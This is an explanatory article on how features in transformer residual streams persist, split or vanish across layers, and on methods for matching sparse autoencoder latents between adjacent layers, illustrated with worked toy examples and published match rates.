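# How features persist, change and disappear across the layers of a transformer

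## What does it mean to follow a feature through a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, has 12 layers, and Google's Gemma 2 9B has 42. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. As the vectors pass through the layers, they come to carry information about properties of the text, for example that a passage is in French, or that "bank" here means the side of a river. Researchers who study the inner workings of these models call such a property a feature if the model represents it.

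A feature present after layer 5 may still be present after layer 20, or it may have changed or vanished. A later layer may also have computed it again. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what a layer does to the vector and decide what counts as the same feature at two different layers.

### The residual stream

Each layer consists of two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. With h for the vector that enters a layer, the update equations in Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, come to

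$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h))$$

$$h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h'))$$

and h'' enters the next layer. The running vector is the residual stream, and the vector that a sublayer adds to it is a write. (An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head's output is a write too.) Transformers with this layout, in which the sublayers read a normalised copy while the stream itself stays unnormalised, go by the name of pre-norm transformers. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models that Csordás and colleagues study are of this kind.

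Unrolling the equations shows that the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and every write so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) therefore describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. If layer 3 writes a vector v, then v is still a term in the sum at layer 30, unchanged, and it cancels out only if a later sublayer writes something close to −v. The paper reports hints of such cancellation in MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions.

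What a sublayer receives, though, is Norm(h). Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, the variant that Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, skips the subtraction:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \alpha_i \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}}$$

Here d is the number of entries and the α's are learned scales. LayerNorm gives the same output for (1, 2, 6), for its double (2, 4, 12), and for (11, 12, 16), which adds 10 to each entry of the first vector. RMSNorm gives the same output for the first two vectors but a different one for the third. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes LayerNorm as projecting the vector onto the plane of vectors with mean zero and then onto a sphere, and RMSNorm as projecting it only onto the sphere.

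So no sublayer can recover the length of the stream from the normalised copy, and under LayerNorm it can't recover the component along (1, 1, …, 1) either. The missing component seems to matter little, since *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that removing it is redundant once a model is trained. Length matters more, because it changes the scale at which sublayers receive a write, even when the write itself stays the same. A write of length 5 is half as long as a stream of length 10, but only a tenth as long as a stream of length 50.

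### Why directions in different layers are comparable

The additive path also explains why it makes sense to ask whether a direction in layer 5 is "the same" as one in layer 20. Because h'' contains h unchanged as one term of a sum, any change of coordinates has to apply to the whole stream at once. If each layer's output replaced the last instead, one could rotate the space between two layers and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. This would change the directions at that point without changing what the network computes, so comparing directions across layers would not be meaningful.

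Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that treats all coordinates alike, then multiplied one random rotation into every matrix that reads from the stream and the reverse rotation into every matrix that writes to it. The change in the test loss was tiny beside a baseline of about 3.02 nats. Individual coordinates of the stream thus need have no meaning, while the angles between directions survive. The usual measure of such an angle is cosine similarity,

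$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. One complication is that ordinary trained models do favour some coordinates. In a 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates out of 1,280 with extreme values, an effect that Elhage and colleagues provisionally blame on the training algorithm, Adam.

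A shared space makes the comparison meaningful. It doesn't oblige a model to keep a feature in one direction, and it says even less about what later layers do with a write that is still there. The latter point is the subject of John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had written of the stream's "deeply linear structure", and interpretability researchers often appeal to it. Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. Suppose one adds a vector v to the stream after layer q. It would be convenient if the stream after a later layer ℓ were simply the old stream plus v. What one gets is

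$$h_\ell^{\text{new}} = h_\ell + v + \sum_{j} \Delta w_j$$

where the sum runs over all sublayers between q and ℓ, and Δw_j is the change in sublayer j's write. Those changes depend on v in a non-linear way, through the MLPs and the normalisation, and attention brings in material from other tokens besides. They could cancel v or amplify it. Hewitt adds that a network with no additive path at all is also a weighted sum of its sublayers' outputs, with weight 1 on the last and 0 on the others, so that linearity in this sense is cheap.

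This seems right about prediction, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that an old write keeps a weight of 1 in the sum, which is all that persistence by default requires. Hewitt also accepts that adding vectors to the stream often changes a model's behaviour in the intended way, but treats this as an experimental finding that the architecture doesn't guarantee. Any claim that a feature found in two layers has the same function in both also needs experimental evidence, because the architecture doesn't guarantee that either.

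### Finding the features

To follow a feature, we need a way to pick it out of the residual stream. The working assumption is that each feature lies along a direction. If features 1, 2, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the vector in the stream is roughly x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue for this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but concede that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily.

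"Toy Models of Superposition" also shows why the directions are hard to find. In one experiment, a very small network had to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When most features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored extra features at angles to one another. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that are only nearly perpendicular, is called superposition. It causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. If language models do the same, their features can't be read off individual coordinates or any small set of perpendicular axes.

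A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the stream vector h into a much longer list z, nearly all zeros, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the few active entries. A common SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 entries for a stream of 2,304 dimensions. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², usually along with a penalty on the number of active entries. The function σ makes z sparse. One choice of σ, TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Another, JumpReLU, keeps an entry only if it exceeds a threshold learned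 for that entry.

Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its decoder direction. A latent is an estimate of a feature, and it may combine two features or cover only part of one. Anything left in the reconstruction error h − ĥ has no latent, so a feature can disappear from the dictionary at some layer while the model still represents it.

Two further tools show what a latent does. Ablation means removing the latent's contribution from the stream, running the rest of the model and measuring what changes. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to a vector from the middle of the model, as if the model ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores (logits). Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, apply the lens to decoder directions to find out which tokens a latent would promote. Hewitt's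 argument implies that the lens isn't automatically valid before the last layer, so its validity has to be checked case by case.

### Four tests of sameness

Suppose SAEs at layers 10 and 11 each have a latent that seems to be about cats. A researcher could use at least four tests to decide whether the two latents stand for the same feature. The first two are to compare their decoder directions and to check whether they are active on the same tokens. The third is to compare descriptions of them, which a language model usually writes from examples of text that activate each latent. The fourth is to ablate each latent and compare the effects. Two latents that pass the chosen test count as a match.

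The tests can disagree, as this toy example with invented numbers shows. The stream has two dimensions, latent A is in layer 10, and latents B and C in layer 11 are the candidate matches for A. The logit of the token "purr" is the dot product of the stream with (0.8, −0.6). The last column shows how much ablating the latent at the token "cat" lowers that logit, ignoring normalisation and any resulting changes in later layers.

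| Latent | Decoder direction | Activation on "cat", "kitten", "dog" | Description | Drop in "purr" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 4, 3, 0 | cats | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 8, 6, 0 | cats | 8 × 0 = 0 |
| C | (0.96, 0.28) | 3, 0, 4 | pets | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |

A continues as C if we match features by direction, since the cosine similarity is 0.96 for C and 0.6 for B. It continues as B if we match by tokens, since B's activations are exactly proportional to A's (cosine similarity 1, against 0.48 for C). Matching by description also gives B, while matching by the effect on "purr" gives C. Descriptions and tokens can also give different results. If B were active only on "lion" and "tiger", "cats" would still be a fair description of both A and B, but they would have no tokens in common.

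Real latents behave like this too. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a single dictionary on all the layers of an 18-layer model. Each latent has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction for every layer, so a feature counts as the same across layers if it is active on the same data. Most directions were much more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance. They still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent stayed strong, and some of these features would count as lost under a strict test of direction. The result can't show which test is right, because the dictionary was built to identify features by the tokens they are active on.

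Direction and description agree better, at least at the extremes of persistence. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared latents across the layers of GPT-2 Small. The average similarity between descriptions was 0.68 for pairs that persisted far more strongly than chance and 0.16 for pairs with low persistence. The gap was narrower in Gemma 2 2B, at 0.61 against 0.32.

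A feature's causal role can differ from what activates it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, described latents both by what activates them and by which tokens they promote. Among latents with reliable descriptions of both kinds, the two meanings were not equivalent for 70.7%. For example, a latent that is active on "cat" might promote "cute" and "lovely". A description based only on activating text can therefore be accurate but miss what the latent does.

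Features are also hard to follow through a transformer because their typical role changes with depth. Arad and colleagues scored 100 latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to reflect the tokens that activated them and had almost no direct effect on the output. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. One latent in layer 8 responded to "primary" but could not usefully steer the model's text, while one in layer 22 made the model write about hair, although the tokens that activated it had no apparent connection to hair. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both counts, which might be a property of the model or an artifact of the logit lens, which both scores rely on. Cho and colleagues found a related pattern when they ablated latents that respond to a single word. Ablating early latents disrupted the layers that followed, while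 ablating late ones changed the output directly. Nearly every pair of latents in distant layers would therefore fail a strict version of the causal test, because the early latent acts through layers that the late one cannot affect.

Ablation effects also depend on how the SAE was trained. Cho and colleagues report that these effects differed more between SAE families than between models of different sizes within one family. With the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within twice its earlier rank in 96–98% of cases. An apparent change of role between two layers is therefore hard to interpret unless the SAEs at both layers were trained the same way.

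Comparing directions takes the least compute of the tests because it needs only the SAEs' weights and no text. Several methods for matching latents between layers build on this comparison, so their counts of "persistent" features are primarily counts of persistent directions.

### What can happen to a feature

Laptev and colleagues, who trace latents backwards, call a feature newborn if it has no close match in the previous layer's stream and the current layer appears to have written it. One or more of several things can then happen to the feature in later layers.

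- Passed on: the next layer leaves the feature in place, and a latent there matches it closely. This is a pass-through feature.
- Transformed: the feature continues, but its direction, the tokens that activate it or its effect on the output changes, so that it passes some of the four tests and fails others.
- Split: one feature gives way to several narrower ones, as "cats" might to "pet cats" and "big cats". A larger SAE dictionary can produce the same picture with no change in the model.
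- Merged: several features give way to a single broader one.
- Computed again: a later layer works out a feature that an earlier layer had already written. This is re-derivation, and it can make the ablation of the earlier write look harmless.
- Erased: a later component reads the write and adds its approximate negative, which removes it from the sum.
- Diluted: the write stays in the sum at full size while the stream grows around it, so that after normalisation it makes up a smaller share of what each sublayer receives.

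## How are sparse autoencoder latents matched between adjacent layers?

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and the order of the latents in each dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 500 in layer 5 is no more likely to match latent 500 in layer 6 than any other latent there. A matching method therefore has to find the counterparts among all possible pairs. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner et al., 2024) uses SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 24,576 latents per layer, which makes about 600 million possible pairs for every two adjacent layers.

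Some methods run text through the model and compare the tokens on which latents are active. Others compare only the weights of the two SAEs.

### Comparing activations

Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset, through GPT-2 Small and computed four similarity measures for every pair of latents in adjacent layers. The first is the Pearson correlation. If the upstream latent (the one in the earlier layer) has activation u on a token and the downstream latent has activation d, it is

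$$r = \frac{\sum (u - \bar u)(d - \bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum (u - \bar u)^2 \, \sum (d - \bar d)^2}}$$

where the sums run over all tokens and the bars denote averages. The other three measures only use whether each latent is active. Peak activations differ so much between latents that some would never reach a fixed cut-off and others would nearly always exceed it. Balcells and colleagues therefore count a latent as active on a token if it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum. With U for the set of tokens on which the upstream latent is active and D for the corresponding downstream set, the measures are

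$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U \cup D|}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|D|}$$

Sufficiency is the share of tokens activating the upstream latent that also activate the downstream latent, and necessity is the share of tokens activating the downstream latent that also activate the upstream latent. The following example uses ten tokens and invented activations.

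| Token | "river" | "stream" | "lake" | "pond" | six other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream latent (maximum 10) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Downstream latent (maximum 20) | 20 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The upstream latent is active on four tokens. The downstream latent is active on two, because its activation of 2 on "pond" is below its cut-off of 4. Jaccard similarity is 2/4 = 0.5, sufficiency is 2/4 = 0.5 and necessity is 2/2 = 1. The Pearson correlation is about 0.82. Pearson and Jaccard are symmetric, so they can't show which latent is broader. Necessity and sufficiency show that the upstream latent is broader, because the downstream latent never fires without it, but it fires on two tokens without the downstream latent. We would expect this pattern if the downstream latent covered only running water.

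The measures are simple but take a lot of computation. Twelve layers of latents on 10 million tokens produce about 3 trillion activations, too many to store, so Balcells and colleagues processed the text in small batches and kept only running counts and sums. The resulting tables of similarities took up about 100 GB. Rare latents are also a problem. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs were active together on ten or fewer of the 10 million tokens, and a correlation based on so few tokens may be spurious. Increasing the sample to 100 million tokens changed a pair's Pearson correlation by only 0.00019 on average. But most pairs have a similarity close to zero at either sample size, so this average is weak evidence about the few pairs that could be matches.

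Matching latents by correlation also requires a cut-off. An experimenter set one by looking at random pairs of latents near a given correlation, judging from their descriptions whether they meant the same thing, and raising or lowering the value accordingly, ending at about 0.95. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, and some were wrong. For example, it described one latent in layer 3 as "names followed by a country or position", but the latent's top tokens showed that it responds to "aur", just like the latent in layer 4 with which it correlates at 0.998.

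The cut-off of 0.95 looks strict. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained two sets of SAEs on the same model, Pythia-160M, with different random seeds, and looked for each latent's best-correlated partner in the other set over a million tokens. The average correlation was only 0.81. A latent may therefore have no partner above 0.95 in the next layer only because of variation in SAE training. The cut-off probably also favours simple features. When Wang and colleagues matched Pythia with Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, the pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly latents for single tokens. Latents for more complex patterns typically reached 0.3 to 0.8, because two latents can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it.

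Correlation can't show that the upstream latent causes the downstream one to fire. Balcells and colleagues tested for causation by ablating upstream latents in a sample of pairs across the range of similarities. The average effect on the downstream latent rose with all four measures, though least clearly with Jaccard. Because they ablated one latent at a time, they would have missed cases where either of two upstream latents is enough to activate the downstream one, since removing only one of them changes nothing.

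### Comparing weights: SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, proposed a method called SAE Match that needs only the SAEs' weights. It treats the dictionaries of two layers as the same list in a different order, and looks for the reordering (permutation) that brings them closest together. Let a_i be the decoder direction of latent i in layer A, and b_π(i) that of its partner in layer B. The method then solves

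$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \lVert a_i - b_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2$$

over all one-to-one pairings π. If we expand the square, the lengths of the a's and b's add up to the same total for every pairing, and only the term −2 Σ a_i · b_π(i) depends on π. Minimising the squared error is therefore the same as maximising the sum of the dot products of the paired directions.

Matching the latents is a linear assignment problem, like distributing jobs among workers at the lowest total cost. Even ten latents per layer can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, but standard solvers find the best matching without trying them all. For the Gemma 2 2B SAEs with 16,384 latents, the solver starts from a table of about 268 million values, one for each pair of latents. The running time of exact solvers grows roughly with the cube of the dictionary size in the worst case, so matching becomes slow for much larger dictionaries.

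The formula above uses only decoder directions. Balagansky and colleagues added the corresponding errors for the encoder weights and biases in their main experiments. Decoder weights alone worked about as well in a test on layers 19 and 20, while encoder weights alone gave poor matches.

The second ingredient of SAE Match is called folding. The residual stream gets longer with depth, but the decoder directions have similar lengths in every layer. The growth instead shows up in the activations, and with them in the thresholds θ that a latent's activation must exceed in a JumpReLU SAE. Folding moves this information into the weights. For a latent with encoder weights e, encoder bias b, decoder direction d and threshold θ, the new values are

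$$e' = \frac{e}{\theta}, \qquad b' = \frac{b}{\theta}, \qquad d' = \theta d, \qquad \theta' = 1$$

Folding doesn't change the SAE's output. If a latent has threshold θ = 2, decoder vector d and activation 6, it contributes 6d to the reconstruction. After folding, the activation is 3, which exceeds the new threshold of 1, and the decoder vector is 2d, so the contribution is still 3 × 2d = 6d. The folded decoder vector θd is the latent's contribution when its activation is at the threshold.

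With decoder directions of length 1, the squared error of a pair is 2 − 2cos before folding, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two directions. After folding it is

$$\theta_A^2 + \theta_B^2 - 2\,\theta_A \theta_B \cos$$

For example, suppose one layer has latents A1 and A2, and an adjacent layer has B1 and B2. The cosine similarities are 0.6 for A1 and B1, 0.8 for A1 and B2, 0.3 for A2 and B1, and 0.4 for A2 and B2. Only two one-to-one pairings are possible.

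| Thresholds | Error of A1–B1 and A2–B2 | Error of A1–B2 and A2–B1 | Better pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not folded | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 | 0.4 + 1.4 = 1.8 | A1–B2, A2–B1 |
| 1 for both A's, 2 for both B's | 2.6 + 3.4 = 6.0 | 1.8 + 3.8 = 5.6 | A1–B2, A2–B1 |
| 1 for both A's, 2 for B1, 1 for B2 | 2.6 + 1.2 = 3.8 | 0.4 + 3.8 = 4.2 | A1–B1, A2–B2 |

When every threshold in layer B is twice as high as in layer A, the errors roughly triple but the better pairing stays the same. Even two latents with identical directions would have an error of 1, because one folded vector is twice as long as the other. The pairing changes only in the last row, where the thresholds differ within layer B. B1 now has the longer vector, so a bad partner for B1 adds more error than a bad partner for B2, and the better pairing matches B1 with A1. If folding improves a pairing based on decoder directions, the improvement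 must therefore come from differences between latents in the same layer, not from growth of the stream that raises all thresholds by the same factor.

Balagansky and colleagues found that folding improved the results of two tests described below, the comparison of descriptions and the rate of joint activation. They also report that matching without folding gives a higher error on folded weights, but this is hardly evidence for folding, since folded matching minimises exactly that error. Laptev and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, folding hardly changed the quality of the permutations unless the comparison included the encoder bias. Folding did help when they used a finished matching to predict the next layer's stream, because it converts activations from the scale of one SAE to that of the other.

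### One-to-one or many-to-one

The matching rule that Laptev and colleagues use for their flow graphs is simpler. For each latent, it takes the latent in the other layer whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity:

$$j = \arg\max_k \; \cos(a, b_k)$$

This is top-1 matching. It takes one matrix multiplication per pair of layers and no solver. A variant, top-k, keeps the k best candidates.

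Unlike SAE Match, top-1 matching lets several latents share a partner. In the example above, B1 and B2 both have A1 as their closest latent in layer A. Top-1 matching returns A1 for both, which would be correct if a general feature had split into two narrower ones. A permutation has to match one of them to A2, even though A2 doesn't resemble either of them much. It also has to give a newborn latent a partner, which may leave another latent without its closest match. A permutation also requires the two dictionaries to be the same size, which top-1 matching doesn't.

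The result of top-1 matching depends on the direction of the search. If we start from layer A instead, A1 and A2 both have B2 as their closest latent, and the example looks like a merger rather than a split. Laptev and colleagues search backwards because they want to know where features come from. Top-1 matching also returns a partner for every latent, even when the closest one is a poor match, so a threshold is needed to exclude poor matches. Laptev and colleagues set different thresholds for different layers.

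Laptev and colleagues compared the two approaches on layers 14 and 15 and found that plain top-1 cosine matching predicted the next layer's stream better than any of the permutations. This is only one pair of layers, but the result makes sense. If the best partner for a latent is already taken, a permutation assigns it a worse one. Nothing in the transformer's architecture corresponds to this constraint. Balagansky and colleagues chose one-to-one matching as a first step and acknowledge that some features don't fit it.

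Both methods assume that the two SAEs describe the same space. This isn't true of the attention and residual stream SAEs in Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. In the 2B model, the attention SAEs read 2,048-dimensional vectors from before the attention output enters the residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions. Their decoder directions can't be compared with those of the residual stream SAEs, so Laptev and colleagues had to train their own attention SAEs.

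More fundamentally, comparing decoder directions ignores when latents are active and how they combine. If a layer computes a new feature from two existing ones, the new feature's direction may resemble neither of theirs. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) found that 88.0% of the strong ablation effects they measured between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M occurred without a decoder cosine similarity of 0.7 or more.

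### Testing the matches on Gemma 2 2B

No one knows the true counterpart of each latent, so researchers have to measure the quality of a matching indirectly. Balagansky and colleagues used three tests on Gemma 2 2B.

In the first test, GPT-4o mini compared the descriptions of matched latents and labelled each pair "same", "maybe" or "different". GPT-4o had written the descriptions, which came from the public database Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini made about 1,600 judgements, covering 100 chains of matched latents across 16 layers, and its verdicts differed little from those of the larger GPT-4o. Pairs with a lower matching error were more likely to be labelled "same". The standard for "same" was fairly loose, however. The model only had to decide whether two descriptions were about the same things, and its instructions gave "words related to data labeling and classification" and "various types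 of labels or identifiers used in a structured format" as an example of a pair that deserved the top score.

The share of SAE Match's pairs labelled "same" was near zero in the early layers and began to rise only after about layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to uneven sparsity. The SAEs for layers 0 to 4 average 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125 active latents per token, so a one-to-one matching has to link dictionaries that represent the residual stream with different numbers of active latents. When they used SAEs with more even sparsity, the matching predicted the next layer's residual stream considerably better.

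But uneven sparsity can explain only part of the failure. From layer 5 to layer 9, the averages all lie between 68 and 73, about as even as in the later layers where matching works, but the judge gave hardly any "same" labels. The experiment with the replacement SAEs doesn't settle the matter either, because it measured how well the stream was predicted, not how well the descriptions agreed. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to describe. If so, the judge's verdicts on early layers depend more on the quality of the descriptions than on the quality of the matches.

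The second test partly supports this reading. It measures joint activation, or how likely matched latents are to be active together. Joint activation was also lower in the early layers but never fell to zero, so some of the pairs that the judge rejected were apparently still active on the same tokens.

The third test uses the matching to skip a layer. It encodes the stream after layer t with that layer's SAE, reorders the activations according to the matching, and decodes them with the SAE of layer t+1:

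$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)} h^{(t)} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}\right), \qquad \hat h^{(t+1)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)} P z + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)}$$

Here P is the permutation matrix. The result replaces the real output of layer t+1, and the rest of the model runs on it. If the matches are good, the result should be close to the real output, and the model's predictions should get only slightly worse. On web text, encyclopedia articles and code, skipping a layer this way had little effect on prediction quality from about layer 10 onwards, except for the last layer on code.

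Balagansky and colleagues also tested a baseline that involves no matching. It encodes and decodes the stream with only the SAE of layer t and uses the result as the output of layer t+1, which assumes that layer t+1 does nothing. SAE Match with folding did about as well as this baseline in the later layers and worse in the early ones. The good results in the later layers therefore show that a single layer changes the stream little and that matching doesn't do much damage, but they don't show that matching captures anything about what the layer changes.

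Sparsity also matters in the later layers. Balagansky and colleagues repeated the test on layers 20 and 21 with five SAEs of different sparsity. The explained variance (the share of the variation in the real stream that the prediction accounts for) was highest at about 70 active latents per token. With fewer, the SAE leaves out too much of the stream. They suggest that with more than 100, there are too many latents to match accurately, and the wrong matches add noise. Methods that did not involve matching showed no such peak. The loss in the model's predictions kept shrinking as more latents were active, so the best sparsity depends on the purpose. Four of the five SAEs for layers 0 to 4 have more than 100 active latents, which may be another reason why matching fails in these early layers, if the result for layers 20 and 21 carries over.

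### Optimal transport and learned maps

Matching latents by direction and matching them by the tokens they activate on can give opposite results. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse, even if both SAEs reconstruct the model's activations perfectly. For example, two latents may have the same direction even though one is active only in English text and the other only in French.

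They also showed how both measures relate to the effect of ablation. If a small change in the stream has a roughly linear effect on the output, and the effect doesn't depend on the input, then the similarity of two latents' effects is

$$s_{\text{effect}} = s_{\text{activation}} \times \cos(Jd_1, Jd_2)$$

where J is the matrix that turns changes in the stream into changes in the output. The second factor is at most 1, so two latents that are rarely active together can't have similar effects across a set of texts. Low decoder similarity rules out nothing, since J may send two perpendicular directions to the same output. This result is for SAEs at the same point in the model and doesn't carry over directly to latents in different layers.

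Suvorikova and colleagues propose a method that can match one latent fractionally to several others. It gives each latent a mass proportional to its mean squared activation. An optimal transport algorithm then moves the mass of one dictionary onto the other in the way that minimises a total penalty, which is smaller for moves between latents with similar activations. If a latent has split into two that each account for half of its mass, the method assigns 50% to each. Each one's activation similarity with the original is only √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so a cut-off of 0.95 would reject both and the feature would seem to have vanished.

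In one of Suvorikova and colleagues' experiments, two SAEs trained on a very small language model each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". The method sent 98.75% of the first latent's mass to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass. A one-to-one match would hide that the second latent also covers much that the first does not. So far, they have tested the method only on SAEs trained at the same location with different seeds. The fractions also depend on the choice of text and on a setting that controls how widely the algorithm spreads the mass.

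In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) apply optimal transport between layers, but to one pair of latents at a time. They represent each latent by the 500 tokens on which it is most active, weighted by activation. To compare latents from two layers, they take the model's internal vectors for both sets of tokens from the same layer. Each latent is then a cloud of weighted points in a shared space, and the distance between two latents is the least movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. Computing this distance for every pair would be too slow, so they compute it only for the 25 candidates whose clouds have the closest centres. Their experiments used 128,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 1.28 million for Gemma 2 2B, far fewer than the 10 million used by Balcells and colleagues.

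For each method, a language model judged 100 matches. The table gives the percentage it considered similar.

| Method | GPT-2 residual stream, layers 5 and 6 | Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, layers 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 68.2 | 58.6 |
| Top-1 decoder cosine | 66.2 | 20.4 |
| Distance between folded decoder vectors | 55.6 | 17.2 |

In the residual stream, optimal transport is ahead of cosine matching by only two latents in a hundred. The gap is much larger when matching latents between the outputs of two MLPs, where there is less reason to expect decoder directions to agree. The residual stream carries what a layer writes to the next layer in the same direction, while an MLP's output contains only what that MLP adds. The last row is also only a partial test of SAE Match, because Cao and colleagues took the nearest vector for each latent instead of solving the assignment problem.

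When Cao and colleagues reduced each cloud to its centre and compared only the centres, they still got 66.4% on GPT-2 and 55.2% on Gemma. Most of the improvement on Gemma therefore comes from comparing tokens in a shared space, and little comes from the optimal transport calculation. The judge also worked from descriptions based on the tokens that activate each latent. The optimal transport method uses the same kind of evidence to match latents, which gives it a built-in advantage over methods that use only weights.

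Balcells and colleagues dropped decoder cosine similarity after unpromising early results on GPT-2. They worried that the residual stream might gradually reorganise its directions, and that a measure based on weights ignores the data. Given the 66.2% figure for cosine matching, the measure seems to work better between adjacent layers of GPT-2 than they expected, though the SAEs were different.

A learned map between layers deals with the first of these worries, because it can follow directions that change in a regular way. *ReSAE* (2026) takes this approach and avoids matching latents altogether. It selects some of the model's layers and fits a linear map with an offset that predicts the stream at each selected layer from the stream at the previous one:

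$$h^{(m+1)} \approx A_m h^{(m)} + c_m$$

The fit uses ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large entries in A_m. The SAE for the later layer is then trained only on the part of the stream that the map doesn't predict. Features that pass through unchanged, or that the layers merely rotate or rescale, should mostly drop out, leaving the new features in the dictionary. But the map also removes any new feature that happens to be linearly predictable from the earlier stream, so the method can't distinguish these features from persistent ones.

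## For how many layers does a feature persist?

Given a matching method and a threshold, we can count how many latents have a match in the next layer. Published match rates between adjacent layers range from about 2% to more than 95%. The lowest rate comes from SAEs trained on Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that processes the genes expressed in a cell much as a language model processes words (Kendiukhov, 2026, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*).

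| Source | Model | Latents per layer | Test for a match | Latents with no match in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 24,576 | Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 | More than half, rising to 80% in later layers |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 24,576 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 86.8% from layer 0 to 1, 16.0% from 1 to 2, then 30–40% |
| Cho and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 82.8% from layer 0 to 1, 51.9% from 1 to 2, under 5% in later layers |
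| Kendiukhov | Geneformer | 4,608 | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | 97–98% |

### From match rates to lifespans

The share of latents that match from one layer to the next doesn't tell us how long features last, because the same latents may survive repeatedly while the rest disappear after one layer. If every latent in GPT-2 Small had a 50% chance of surviving each layer, however long it had already lasted, the average latent would last two layers and about 3% would last six. Balcells and colleagues found a latent for "panic" with counterparts in every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between consecutive layers. But a single example can't show whether more than 3% of latents last that long.

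The Geneformer figures are more informative, because Kendiukhov compared layer 0 directly with many later layers. Of the 4,608 latents in layer 0, 114 had a match in layer 1, 93 in layer 2, 67 in layer 4, 25 in layer 6, 10 in layer 8 and one in layer 10. If every latent had the same 2.5% chance of matching at each step, only about three would still have a match in layer 2. So almost all the losses occur at the first comparison, and the decline after that is slow. Either a small group of latents differs from the rest, or something other than gradual change in the model, perhaps differences between SAE training runs, prevents most latents from matching in any other layer.

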